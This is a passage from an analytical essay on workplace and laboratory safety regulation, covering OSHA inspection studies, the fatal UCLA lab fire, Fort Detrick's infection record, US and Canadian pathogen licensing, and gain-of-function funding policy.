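| Johnson and colleagues | Federal lottery, with later inspections taken into account | 9% fewer serious injuries over five years | Effect of being chosen only just significant |
| Arnold Ventures | Same lottery, analysis planned in advance | 4% fewer serious injuries | p = 0.07 |
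| Li and Singleton | Just above and just below the federal cutoff | About 20% fewer of the more serious injuries in the next year | Wide; no later effect detected |
| Peto and colleagues | 2,520 worksites assigned at random, plus a cutoff comparison | No significant effect | Falls of up to 40% possible |

The results conflict less than they seem. The California firms had 34 employees on average, while the federal programme mostly covered workplaces with at least 40 employees, which may have been more likely to have safety staff already. Li and Singleton's estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff and to a single year. An effect that fades will look smaller when averaged over five years. The federal studies also rely on injuries that employers report to OSHA, but when Johnson and colleagues left out workplaces that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, the estimated effect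 grew slightly.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have greatly exaggerated the benefit. Among workplaces above the federal cutoff, the rate of these more serious injuries fell from 19.1 to 9.5 per 100 full-time workers in four years, although only 30% of those workplaces were inspected under the programme. Injury rates were falling everywhere, and many workplaces were on the list because of one unusually bad year. The crash figures for Hawaii's tour helicopters have the same problem.

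### How inspections work, and whom to inspect

An inspection might prevent injuries because employers fear a fine or because the inspector points out hazards they had missed. Johnson and colleagues tested whether the threat of inspection alone had an effect. Workplaces just above the cutoff for OSHA's inspection list that were not inspected had no fewer injuries afterwards than those just below it. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so many managers could not have known that an inspection had become more likely.

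An inspection combines advice with punishment. The inspector walks through the site looking for hazards, then discusses them with managers. Li and Singleton found that an inspection near the cutoff led, on average, to about five citations and $6,156 in penalties. None of the studies can separate the effect of the fine from that of the advice, but even an employer who already wanted fewer injuries could benefit from the advice.

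OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of roughly 8 million workplaces, so their choice of workplaces matters a lot. According to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years. Choosing workplaces using machine-learning predictions of future injuries would have raised this to 2.1 times, and using predictions of where an inspection would help most would have raised it to 2.2 times.

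The simple rule thus achieves most of the gain, and employers can understand it. Some of the gain may come from choosing larger workplaces, where the same percentage reduction prevents more injuries. OSHA should also keep choosing some workplaces at random, because otherwise it could not easily check the predictions. The researchers value the injuries prevented by an average inspection at $125,000, about 35 times what the inspection costs OSHA, but this ratio leaves out what employers spend fixing hazards.

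In all of these studies, the same safety laws covered both groups throughout, so the results measure what an inspection adds to existing laws, not the effect of passing them. Levine argued that the results are also evidence about the rules themselves, because enforcing costly and useless rules would have hurt firms without preventing injuries. That is reasonable for the rules as a whole, but it does not identify which ones help. The studies also miss any injuries prevented at workplaces that obey the law without being inspected.

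### The laboratory standard and the UCLA fire

OSHA wrote many of its chemical rules for factories, where workers may handle large amounts of one substance for years. A research laboratory uses small amounts of many substances and changes its procedures often. In 1990 OSHA issued a separate standard for laboratories, which requires each employer to write and follow a "chemical hygiene plan". The plan must cover working procedures, protective equipment, ventilation and extra precautions for especially dangerous substances, and name a person responsible for it. Employers must also train staff and provide medical attention after a suspected harmful exposure. The standard protects employees, including paid research assistants, but not students who are not employees. California enforces its own version of the standard.

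This approach lets each laboratory fit its precautions to its work, but it relies on the university to carry out its own plan. Nobody can say with confidence whether injuries fell after 1990. Chemjobber (2016) points out in *There are no available national statistics about injury and illness rates* that there are no national figures for research laboratories specifically.

Sheharbano (Sheri) Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant, joined Patrick Harran's chemistry laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in October 2008, according to C&EN. On 29 December she was using a syringe to transfer tert-butyllithium, which ignites on contact with air. The plunger came out of the barrel, and the liquid ignited and set fire to her synthetic sweater. She was not wearing a laboratory coat. The Center for Public Integrity's *Tragic lab accident kills young worker* (2012) describes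 a colleague trying to smother the flames with his own coat, without thinking of the emergency shower a few feet away. Sangji died 18 days later.

UCLA's own safety officials had criticised the laboratory that October over missing protective coats, according to Physics Today's *How can we improve lab safety in academia* (2009). In 2007, burning ethanol had melted a graduate student's polyester shirt onto his chest in another UCLA laboratory. He was not wearing a protective coat either, and the Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported* says the university failed to report the accident.

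Cal/OSHA concluded that Sangji had not received the training the law required. It also found that UCLA's safety office knew staff in virtually all of its laboratories routinely worked without lab coats, and that the office regarded this as "part of the culture". UCLA accepted a $31,875 fine, according to its student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2009). Harran said that Sangji was an experienced chemist who had done the experiment before.

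*Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2022) reports that in December 2011, almost three years after the fire, prosecutors charged Harran and the university's governing board with wilfully violating safety regulations. Harran was the first American professor to face a felony charge over a worker's death. In July 2012 the university settled by accepting responsibility, endowing a scholarship in Sangji's name, paying Cal/OSHA's costs and agreeing to specific safety measures.

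Harran faced up to four and a half years in prison if convicted. Under a settlement in June 2014, he agreed to teach chemistry to school leavers from the inner city for five years, do 800 hours of other community service, speak to UCLA students about safety and pay $10,000 to the burn centre that had treated Sangji. A judge dismissed the charges in 2018 after Harran had met the terms, so the case never went to trial.

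Pilots usually share the risks they take, but a professor may be in an office while a junior researcher handles the chemical. Much of the harm from a laboratory accident therefore falls on people other than the one who runs the laboratory. A fine of $31,875 gives a large university little reason to change. The threat of prison puts some risk on the professor, though prosecutions are so rare that many professors may not expect one.

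### What changed at the University of California

*A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident* (Gibson, Schröder and Wayne, 2014) describes what UCLA did after a fatal laboratory fire. Within 30 days, a team had inspected more than 300 chemistry laboratories, storerooms and workshops. In eleven laboratories, cabinets for chemicals that react with water stood directly under the emergency showers, and nobody had corrected this for more than a decade. The university did not know how many laboratories or researchers it had.

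UCLA carried out more than four times as many laboratory inspections in 2012 as in 2007. Inspectors now used a 91-item checklist and returned after 48 hours if they found a serious problem. They could stop work that put someone in immediate danger. Every laboratory head had to attend safety training. The chemistry department made flame-resistant coats compulsory and later banned synthetic clothing underneath them, according to the Daily Bruin (2012).

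In 2010 inspectors also began visiting unannounced to check whether researchers were wearing protective equipment, and violations fell sharply within a year. Surprise visits show ordinary behaviour more accurately than scheduled ones.

Gibson and colleagues emphasise improvements in compliance, not injuries. They also had a stake in the result, since Gibson ran the university's safety office. Better compliance probably prevented some burns, but the National Academies' *Safe Science* (2014) warns that training focused on rules can produce compliance without an understanding of hazards, so a researcher may wear the correct coat and still use the wrong syringe.

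Injury counts from before and after the fire would be hard to compare, because people who have just had safety training are more likely to report a burn. The number of people at risk was also uncertain. UCLA's hazard database listed 4,326 laboratory researchers in 2012, but 7,356 people completed the compulsory safety refresher that year. The database missed some people, and the course probably included short-term visitors who spent little time in a laboratory. An injury rate based on the smaller number would be 70% higher than one based on the larger.

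Galasso and colleagues offer better evidence that researchers changed their behaviour. They followed 609 chemistry laboratories across the University of California from 2004 to 2017, comparing those that handled chemicals with those that did only theory and computation. After the fire, laboratories that had often used dangerous substances cut back on flammable ones and on hazardous compounds they had little experience with. The results are based on published research, so they may not reflect unpublished experiments.

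The comparison also tested the concern that safety rules slow science down. Publications from the experimental laboratories fell by about 3% relative to the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results combine the effects of the new rules, the prosecution and the shock of Sangji's death. A university that introduced the same rules without a death might meet more resistance and see less change.

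### Are academic laboratories more dangerous than industrial ones?

In 2013 three chemical industry executives wrote in a trade magazine that OSHA statistics showed researchers were "11 times more likely to get hurt" in an academic laboratory than in an industrial one. The claim, reproduced in *A very good point by Jyllian Kemsley* (Chemjobber, 2013), has circulated widely since. Kemsley, a journalist, objected almost immediately that the figures covered whole institutions, not just their laboratories.

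*Source of the OSHA statement* (Wood-Black, 2016) includes an attempt by Edward Chainani, a safety engineer at the University of Illinois, to check the elevenfold figure. In 2014, chemical manufacturing had 2.3 recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. The rate in education was 2.1 in private and state institutions and 4.1 in those run by local government. These rates do not suggest an elevenfold difference, but the education rates include schools and the manufacturing rate includes factory workers.

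Such broad averages are almost useless for judging how safe laboratories are. Suppose laboratory work makes up 5% of a university's working hours, and the university as a whole has 2.1 injuries per 100 workers. The rate inside the laboratories must be 4.0 if the rate outside them is 2.0, but only 0.2 if the rate outside is 2.2. A small error in the outside rate could therefore make the laboratories look either very dangerous or very safe.

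An older claim, which appeared in a 1995 safety handbook, is that the academic accident rate is 10 to 50 times the industrial rate. According to an email in a thread archived under Cook (2016), it probably came from a remark by the safety trainer Jim Kaufman. Chainani also found that records of chemical releases in nine states showed similar numbers of people hurt in education and in chemical manufacturing. Without data on hours worked, these counts can't be converted into injury rates.

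Surveys have the same weakness. Kansas State University describes one in which 45% of academic laboratory workers had been injured at some point and 30% had witnessed a major injury, although 90% felt safe. Some of those who felt safe may be overconfident, as many pilots are, but a person whose only injury was a small cut could reasonably feel safe. We also can't calculate an accident rate from the 30%, because several people may have witnessed the same accident.

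To test the claim, researchers would need injuries and hours worked for company and university laboratories, using the same definition of an injury and including unpaid students. Even then, stricter company rules might not explain a difference, because workers' ages and habits also differ. The median age of industrial members of the American Chemical Society was 48 in 2010, according to Chemjobber, while students and recent graduates do much of the work in universities. Galasso and colleagues say that industry forbids working alone in a laboratory, but 52% of graduate students in a 2010 survey did so at least occasionally. People working alone have nobody to help them if an accident happens, though working alone may not make an accident more likely.

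## Licensed pathogen laboratories in the United States and Canada

A laboratory-acquired infection is an infection caught through laboratory work, for example by inhaling droplets from a spilled culture or pricking a finger on a contaminated needle. Scientists were counting these infections decades before governments began to license laboratories. Since 2003, American laboratories have needed federal registration to hold the most dangerous pathogens, and since 2015 Canada has required a licence for a much wider range of pathogens.

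### Infections before licensing

The American microbiologist Robert Pike conducted the largest early survey. By the late 1970s he had counted 4,079 laboratory-acquired infections caused by 159 agents, with at least 173 deaths, according to *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections*. The true total was probably much higher, because many laboratories kept no written record of infections.

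Pike's total does not show how dangerous the work was, since nobody knew how many people did it or for how long. According to the same review, yearly infections have fallen since 1965, but later surveys often lacked those figures too. In one from 2002–2004, about a third of clinical laboratories reported at least one infection, which does not show the risk to each worker.

Tuberculosis is one of the few diseases for which infection rates among laboratory workers have been measured. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* gives 0.3 infections a year per 1,000 laboratory workers in Utah, and between 0.035 and 0.56 per 1,000 in British surveys from 1979 to 1989. Another survey found 26.3 per 1,000, so the measured rate must depend heavily on the type of laboratory and the method of counting. Laboratory workers who handled the bacterium had three times the tuberculosis rate of those who did not.

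At the Utah rate, a laboratory with 100 staff would have one case about every 33 years. Like a private pilot, it would therefore have few accidents to learn from.

### Safety cabinets and vaccines at Fort Detrick

The best long-term record comes from Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the US Army developed biological weapons from the 1940s until 1969 and has since studied defences against them. No licensing law covered the site for its first half-century. Its safety staff, led by the physician Arnold Wedum, investigated accidents, tested which procedures released microbes into the air and developed equipment to contain them. The most important device was the safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that keeps contaminated air away from the worker. The strictest type is completely closed, and the worker reaches in through attached gloves.

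The totals in this table come from adding up the cases listed in the National Research Council's *Comparative Evaluation of Procedures and Regulations for Biocontainment Facilities* (2010).

| Decade | Infections at Fort Detrick | Changes in the same decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 128 | First safety cabinets |
| 1950s | 205 | Better cabinets, air filters, anthrax and tularaemia vaccines |
| 1960s | 42 | More vaccines, new containment laboratories, end of the weapons programme |
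| 1970s | 11 | First national safety guidelines |
| 1980s | 3 | National safety manual, compulsory for laboratories with federal health research grants |
| 1990s | 6 | First select agent rule |
| 2000s | 3 | Registration and background checks |

Infections were 80% lower in the 1960s than in the 1950s, and 95% lower in the 1970s. Nearly all of the decline came before the first select agent rule, so the rule cannot explain it.

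*Safety Program at Camp Detrick, 1944 to 1953* (Wedum, 1953) compares individual buildings. Illnesses peaked in 1951 and fell after ventilated cabinets arrived in large numbers in 1951–52. Staff in one building worked with brucella, a bacterium that causes recurring fevers, for 16 months without a case. No building at the site had previously gone 12 months without one. Infections continued in an obsolete pilot plant and in buildings without the known safety equipment.

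This is better evidence than the site's total, because all the buildings belonged to the same organisation in the same years. But Wedum also reported that supervisors in some of the worse buildings did not fully cooperate on safety, so the cabinets may not explain the whole difference between buildings. As safety director, he also had a stake in the result.

Vaccines gave incomplete protection. Wedum recorded ten hospital cases of psittacosis, a lung infection usually caught from birds, among vaccinated staff, and concluded that a large enough dose could overwhelm their immunity. Brucellosis fell from 43 cases in the 1950s to one in the 1960s, although Wedum's list of vaccines included none against it. Q fever fell only from 32 cases to 23, although staff already had a vaccine for it in 1953. This suggests that cabinets protected staff more than vaccines did, unless the Army cut its work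 with brucella.

The National Research Council said that the falling numbers "clearly reflect" better practices and equipment. These probably explain much of the fall, but the table gives counts, not rates. The end of the weapons programme must have reduced the amount of risky work, and therefore the number of infections in the 1970s, even if each hour of work was no safer.

Fort Detrick achieved this without a licensing law, but the Army could order its staff to use a cabinet, and Wedum refused to accept new hazardous work that lacked adequate safety equipment. Even so, he complained of "passive resistance to safety" among some supervisors. He blamed the remaining illnesses mainly on a shortage of engineering staff, which delayed installing equipment that people already knew how to make. A university would have less power over its professors than the Army had over its laboratories, and possibly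 less money for equipment.

### The Federal Select Agent Program

American law on pathogen laboratories was first written to improve security rather than to prevent accidents. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* traces it to a 1996 Act that required the government to list dangerous agents and control their transfer. In 2001, anthrax spores mailed to politicians and journalists infected 22 people, five of whom died. Congress responded by restricting who could handle the listed agents and, in 2002, by strengthening federal oversight of the laboratories that held them.

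The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, runs the resulting programme jointly with the Department of Agriculture. The Federal Select Agent Program sets out the process in its annual report for 2024:

1. The laboratory applies for registration. It lists the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the work they will do and the rooms they will use.
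2. Officials review the application and inspect the site. If it meets the rules, they issue a certificate, which the laboratory must usually renew at least every three years.
3. The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access, and repeats the check every three years.
4. Inspectors return, sometimes unannounced. They can suspend or revoke a registration, or refer the laboratory for a possible fine.
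5. The laboratory must get permission before it transfers an agent, and must immediately report any theft, loss or release.

Each person submits a form and two fingerprint cards for the background check, according to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*. The FBI looks for specific legal grounds for barring them. In 2024 it barred 18 people, seven of them for being in the country unlawfully and six for serious criminal convictions. The check does not test whether a scientist can work safely. Laboratories have to train their own staff, so the programme has no outside examiner like the one who tests a pilot.

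At the end of 2024 the programme covered 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people. Inspectors made 196 visits that year. They did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and they referred one laboratory for investigation over its inventory and records. The small number of sanctions could mean that laboratories comply well, or that officials prefer to help them correct problems. In 2025 the programme issued 164 inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 working days, according to a Federal Select Agent Program summary. A prompt report helps a laboratory fix a hazard sooner, but the figure does not measure whether accidents became rarer.

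### Thefts, losses and releases

A loss means a laboratory cannot account for an agent. A release means a worker was exposed or an agent escaped its main containment, such as a cabinet. Henkel and colleagues analysed the reports from 2004 to 2010, and *Pathogen Security* gives their results. The figures for 2020 come from the Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021).

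| Period | Thefts | Losses | Releases | Releases per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | 0 | 88 | 639 | 91 |
| 2020 | 0 | 13 | 158 | 158 |
| 2024 | 0 | 9 | 273 | 273 |

Most reported losses are probably record-keeping errors. Of the 88 losses reported from 2004 to 2010, investigators confirmed only one, a fungus shipment that a commercial carrier had destroyed by mistake. That was one confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers. Of the nine losses reported in 2024, eight were record-keeping problems, and in the other the laboratory found the missing agent.

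Reported releases tripled between the first period and 2024, but unregistered laboratories sent in 190 of the 273 reports in 2024. These are typically hospital or diagnostic laboratories that discover a select agent in a patient's sample after someone has handled it on an open bench. They must report the exposure even though they never planned to work with the agent.

The difference is larger if one counts people. After releases in 2024, 945 people received medical monitoring or treatment, and 876 of them (93%) worked at unregistered laboratories. The other 69 worked at registered ones, or about 8 for every 1,000 people approved to handle select agents. Nobody became ill in either group. The figures suggest that many exposures happen outside the laboratories that the programme inspects. They do not show that registration makes work safer, because a researcher who knows that a tube contains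 plague bacteria will take precautions that a hospital technician has no reason to take.

The programme reports that since 2003 work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and caused no known illness among the public. This is weak evidence that the rules work, because a laboratory could have no reported infections among the public even before registration was required. The National Research Council found no reported infections in the community from laboratory work at Fort Detrick at any time since the 1940s, including the decades when hundreds of its workers fell ill.

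### Failures at regulated laboratories in 2014

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent anthrax bacteria to less secure laboratories. Its staff believed the bacteria were dead but had not made sure, and dozens of workers may have come into contact with live spores. None fell ill. In July the CDC disclosed that another of its laboratories had contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the much more dangerous H5N1 strain and shipped it to an Agriculture Department laboratory. That same month, workers clearing out a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s.

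The anthrax mistake had been made before. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes vaccine researchers who, according to a 2004 account, injected 50 mice with anthrax they thought heat had killed. When 49 of the mice quickly died, the researchers realised they had been handling live bacteria. A system that spread such warnings well might have led every laboratory to test its samples before sending them out.

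An earlier case of forgotten vials came to light in 2009, when Fort Detrick stopped work to count everything in its freezers. It found 9,079 vials that were not listed in its inventory, including 141 that contained select agents. Departing scientists had left many of them behind. If any had been stolen, an inventory check would not have revealed the theft.

The CDC helped to enforce the rules that its own laboratories broke, so ignorance of the law can hardly explain the failures. The failures show that registration does not guarantee safe work. It may still prevent some mistakes, but nobody knows how many the same laboratories would have made without it.

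### Canada's pathogen law

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, which came fully into force in December 2015, covers far more laboratories than the American programme. The government sorts microbes into four risk groups by how much harm they can do to a person and to the population, and generally requires a licence for work with anything in group 2 or above. Group 2 includes common bacteria such as salmonella.

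Each licence holder must name a biological safety officer, who checks that the laboratory follows the law, arranges training and helps investigate accidents. This makes one person on site responsible for safety, while an inspector might visit only occasionally. The laboratory must also report incidents to the Public Health Agency of Canada without delay, and later report the causes and what it has done about them.

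*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) covers the 185 reports the agency received that year, or about 176 per 1,000 licences. The agency confirmed that 71 of the incidents (67.5 per 1,000 licences) had exposed someone to a pathogen or toxin. These 71 incidents affected 132 people. One incident led to a confirmed infection and two to suspected infections.

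Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, followed the outcomes for 1,058 people affected from 2016 to 2024. Most of them (96.6%) did not develop an infection. About 36 people did, or four a year.

Laboratories usually named more than one cause for each exposure in 2024. They cited human factors in 62% of incidents, inadequate or ignored written procedures in 38%, equipment in 34% and training in 32%. Poor management or oversight contributed to 28%, and poor communication to 25%. The "human factors" category combines cutting corners with honest mistakes. Enforcement might help to reduce corner-cutting, but better equipment or a simpler procedure would probably do more to prevent honest mistakes.

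The descriptions of the accidents are more useful. Technicians often opened culture plates on an open bench before they knew that the plates contained a dangerous microbe. A safety cabinet would have contained the droplets, as it did at Fort Detrick seventy years earlier. Tran and Gauthier's team recommends more use of cabinets, but acknowledges that this may not be common practice for such work. Inspectors could fairly easily check whether laboratories use them.

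Experienced workers still had accidents. Technicians made up 77% of the people affected in 2024 and had a median of 8.5 years of laboratory experience. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, likewise found that most of the people infected in nine incidents were well educated and experienced. As with airline first officers, these figures can't show whether experience reduces risk unless we also know how much of the work experienced people do.

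Differences between sectors are just as hard to interpret. From 2016 to 2023, academic laboratories averaged 107 exposures a year per 1,000 licences, and private companies averaged 11.5. But a licence might cover a small company or a large university department, and the agency does not record how many people work under each. Companies may also report less. These rates are therefore not enough to conclude that universities are nine times as dangerous, which is similar to the conclusion the chemical executives drew.

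The two countries' rates can't be compared for the same reason. Registered American laboratories reported 83 releases in 2024, or 361 per 1,000 organisations, more than five times Canada's rate of exposures. But the American figure includes releases that posed little or no risk of exposing anyone, and some American organisations have many laboratories. Most Canadian licences cover only group 2 microbes. The Canadian count also excludes exposures from patients' original samples, which the American count can include.

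### How reports can rise while accidents fall

Confirmed laboratory exposures in Canada rose by 78% from 2022 to 2024. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports 40, or 38 per 1,000 licences. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 63. There were 71 in 2024.

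A rise in reported exposures may not mean that laboratories have become more dangerous. Suppose that licensed laboratories have 200 exposures in a year and report 30% of them, or 60. The agency then runs training courses and inspections. The next year there are only 150 exposures, but staff report half of them, or 75. Reports have risen by 25% even though exposures have fallen by 25%, so anyone who judged the law by the number of reports would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

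The regulator sees only the accidents that people report. When accidents fall by a quarter, the number of reports still rises if the share reported grows by more than a third, for example from 30% to above 40%.

Better reporting may have raised the Canadian rate in this way. The agency had promoted the reporting system through webinars, courses and inspections, and by 2024 the typical delay before a report had fallen to five days, the shortest since 2020. If the share of accidents reported had grown from, say, 40% to 71% between 2022 and 2024, that alone could explain the whole rise. Tran and Gauthier's team also mention the return to normal work after the pandemic, which would have increased exposures because people were doing more laboratory work. Chance could explain part of the increase as well, since the 2024 rate was not significantly different from the 2016–2023 average of 55.5.

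Infections offer a partial check, because a sick worker is harder to overlook than a spill. Suppose that in the example 3% of exposures cause an infection and every infection is reported. Infections would then fall from an average of 6 to 4.5 a year, and from 10% to 6% of reports. In *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) found 25 confirmed or suspected infections among 781 people exposed from 2016 to 2022, or 3.2%. In 2024 the share was 2.3%, or 3 out of 132. The drop is consistent with better reporting, but at the earlier rate there would have been only about one more case.

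Laboratories report to the agency that licenses them, so they also have a reason to stay silent that pilots who report to NASA do not. A law with severe penalties could therefore reduce the number of reports without preventing any accidents.

### What the rules cost research

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) tested whether the tighter rules had driven scientists away. The study counted publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. For comparison, it examined research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not a select agent.

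Research on the two regulated agents continued to grow after 2002. The number of papers and authors increased, new scientists kept entering the field, and more institutions worked together. However, authors left the field more quickly than before, which did not happen in research on the comparison bacterium. The largest change was in cost, as each paper on the regulated agents took roughly two to five times as much American research funding as before.

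The rules probably account for some of that increase, since guards, inventories and background checks all take money and time. But the government also greatly increased its spending on biological defence after the anthrax letters. Some of the new money went to training newcomers and equipping laboratories, so the surge would probably have produced fewer papers per dollar even without new rules. Comparison with the other bacterium does not correct for this, because research on it did not receive the same surge. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* also notes that government agencies added stricter security programmes of their own, so the federal law was not the only source of new requirements.

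Delays can also burden applicants. Two of the 15 applications that the American programme considered in 2024 had been waiting since 2019. Officials approved one of them in 2024, and the other applicant withdrew. From 2015 to 2024, 105 organisations gave up their registrations. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, but others may have found the rules too much trouble.

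Such departures would reduce accidents by reducing the amount of work. Whether this is a benefit depends on which research stops. Society loses very little if a laboratory destroys samples it had no use for, but if it abandons a promising vaccine, the rule may cause more deaths than it prevents, and accident statistics would not show this.

### Leadership or more regulation

David Franz once commanded the Army's research institute at Fort Detrick, and James Le Duc directed the Galveston National Laboratory in Texas. In *Technology Advances, High-Risk Research, and a Safe Way Forward*, Franz and Le Duc (2021) argue that good leadership and education would improve safety more than another layer of regulation would. They say that most scientists are careful, but that governments respond to the mistakes or crimes of a few with crude rules that burden everyone. They want responsibility to lie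 "near the bench rather than the Beltway", with the people who run laboratories instead of officials in Washington.

They argue that an inspector sees a laboratory only occasionally, but a director can stop a dangerous idea before anyone applies for money to pursue it. They also think that a director who is open about mistakes will hear about problems early. In an earlier article, Franz wrote that his years at the Army institute had taught him that a culture of responsibility and trust makes a laboratory productive as well as safe.

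The causes of accidents give this view some support. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 laboratory infections and escapes worldwide from 2000 to 2021, in which errors in following procedures accounted for 69%. At Fort Detrick in 2000, a scientist who had not been wearing gloves caught glanders, a disease of horses that no American was known to have had since 1945. He went to an outside doctor and did not say what he worked with, which delayed the diagnosis. A rule already required him to report his illness promptly, so a supervisor who noticed the missing gloves would probably have helped more than another rule.

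Franz and Le Duc are less convincing when they use the good safety record of modern American laboratories as evidence against more rules. Laboratories achieved much of that record while the select agent rules were in force, so it could equally be evidence that the rules work. They concede that there are no good measures of whether regulation works. They also claim that there has been no laboratory-acquired disease, but three workers at Franz's former institute caught infections in the 2000s alone.

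A more basic objection is that some leaders are better than others. Franz and Le Duc expect most high-containment laboratories to have responsible leaders with or without government oversight, and accept that some people will always be careless. A law is most useful in laboratories with bad leaders, who are the least likely to take advice about leadership. The rest of society also has a stake in these laboratories. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, six laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and China caught the virus at work. The Taiwanese case came from a level 4 laboratory, the type Franz and Le Duc consider the best managed.

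Leadership isn't free either, although Franz and Le Duc say it "costs nothing". In 1953, Wedum had the authority and knowledge to prevent infections, but not enough engineers.

Others want the federal government to do more. Gillum (2025), in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, argues that responsibility is spread over too many agencies and that biosafety needs leadership from the top of government. Gillum shares some of Franz and Le Duc's dislike of rigid rules and wants flexible oversight that follows a project from start to finish. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M's Bush School, proposes a new agency separate from any that funds, conducts or promotes life sciences research. The argument for this separation resembles the one for taking crash investigations away from the aviation regulator, and the CDC's failures in 2014 lend it some support.

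*Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, a response to Gillum published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the United States oversees a little research heavily and much of the rest lightly, with nothing in between. According to GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), federal agencies have issued guidelines for biomedical laboratories in general, but the strict legal duties apply mainly to the 230 registered organisations. If the criticism is right, adding rules for registered laboratories would worsen the imbalance, and extending a few simple duties to unregistered ones might achieve more.

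Canada requires local leadership by law through its safety officers, which suggests that leadership and regulation are not entirely alternatives. Even when a law makes a laboratory appoint a safety officer and train its staff, however, the director may still ignore them.

### Whether licensing reduced accidents

Neither country's data can show that licensing reduced accidents. Canada launched its national reporting system in the same month that the law took full effect, so it has no earlier count for comparison. Comparing American reports of releases before and after 2003 would raise a similar problem, because the surveys of earlier decades relied on published cases and questionnaires and would have missed many of the small exposures that laboratories must now report.

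There are enough ordinary infections to detect a large change in risk, but there is no baseline from before the law to compare them with. About 36 people in Canada developed infections from 2016 to 2024. If the law had halved the risk, a similar count for the previous nine years would have found about 72, a difference far too large to blame on chance. Canada could therefore have learned a lot by requiring reports several years before it required licences. Escapes that start epidemics would still be too rare for such a comparison.

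Both countries also need better measures of exposure. Hours spent working with each type of pathogen would be ideal, but even the number of people working under each licence would be a big improvement.

Researchers could compare infections from agents removed from the American list of select agents, which the government revised in January 2025, with infections from agents that stayed on it. But laboratories no longer have to report releases of an agent once it leaves the list, so researchers would lose the data they need for the comparison. The government could solve this by keeping the duty to report for a few years after it drops the other requirements.

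Random inspections, like those in California's workplaces, would be a stronger test. As in the California study, success would have to be measured with something other than the employer's own records. One option is routine blood tests, which have sometimes revealed past infections in laboratory workers who could not recall any accident. A regulator could store blood samples from staff at inspected and uninspected laboratories, test them a few years later, and compare how many people in each group had been infected.

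## Rules for research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Licences for pathogen laboratories mainly control who may hold a dangerous microbe and where. Another set of American rules covers experiments that could make a microbe more dangerous and start a pandemic, so nearly all the possible harm would fall on people not involved in the research.

### What counts as gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a microbe or toxin so that it causes disease more readily, spreads more easily or infects new species. Scientists use it to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

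The controversy began with the H5N1 strain of bird flu, which in the early 2000s killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. Researchers at two laboratories looked for genetic changes that would let it spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for the same changes in nature. Both teams produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* describes how a federal advisory board asked the teams to delay publication, fearing that someone could use the details to make a weapon.

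In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year and then ended it themselves, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

Scientists dispute the term "gain-of-function" because, taken literally, it covers a lot of harmless work. Fouchier points out in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that researchers made the measles vaccine by adapting the virus to laboratory cells, which weakened it in people. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop where scientists with differing views found that the worrying experiments are a very small fraction of all biology. Regulators still have to identify that fraction in advance, but often nobody knows what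 a modified virus will do until someone has made it.

### From a funding pause to a ban

Since 2014 the American government has controlled this research mainly by deciding what it will pay for.

| Measure | Who decides | What it covers | Privately funded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, October 2014 | The health department stops new funding | Gain-of-function work on SARS, MERS and other potential pandemic pathogens | Not covered |
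| Framework, December 2017 | Funding agency, after review by the health department | Enhanced versions of potential pandemic pathogens | Not covered |
| Policy, 2024 | Funding agency, after reviews that depend on the risk | The same, plus other risky work on listed agents | Encouraged to follow it |
| Executive order, May 2025 | The White House orders agencies to suspend projects | Work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" | Not suspended |
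| Policy, July 2026 | Banned outright, or funding agency after outside review | Seven outcomes, in any pathogen | Universities with federal funding must report it |
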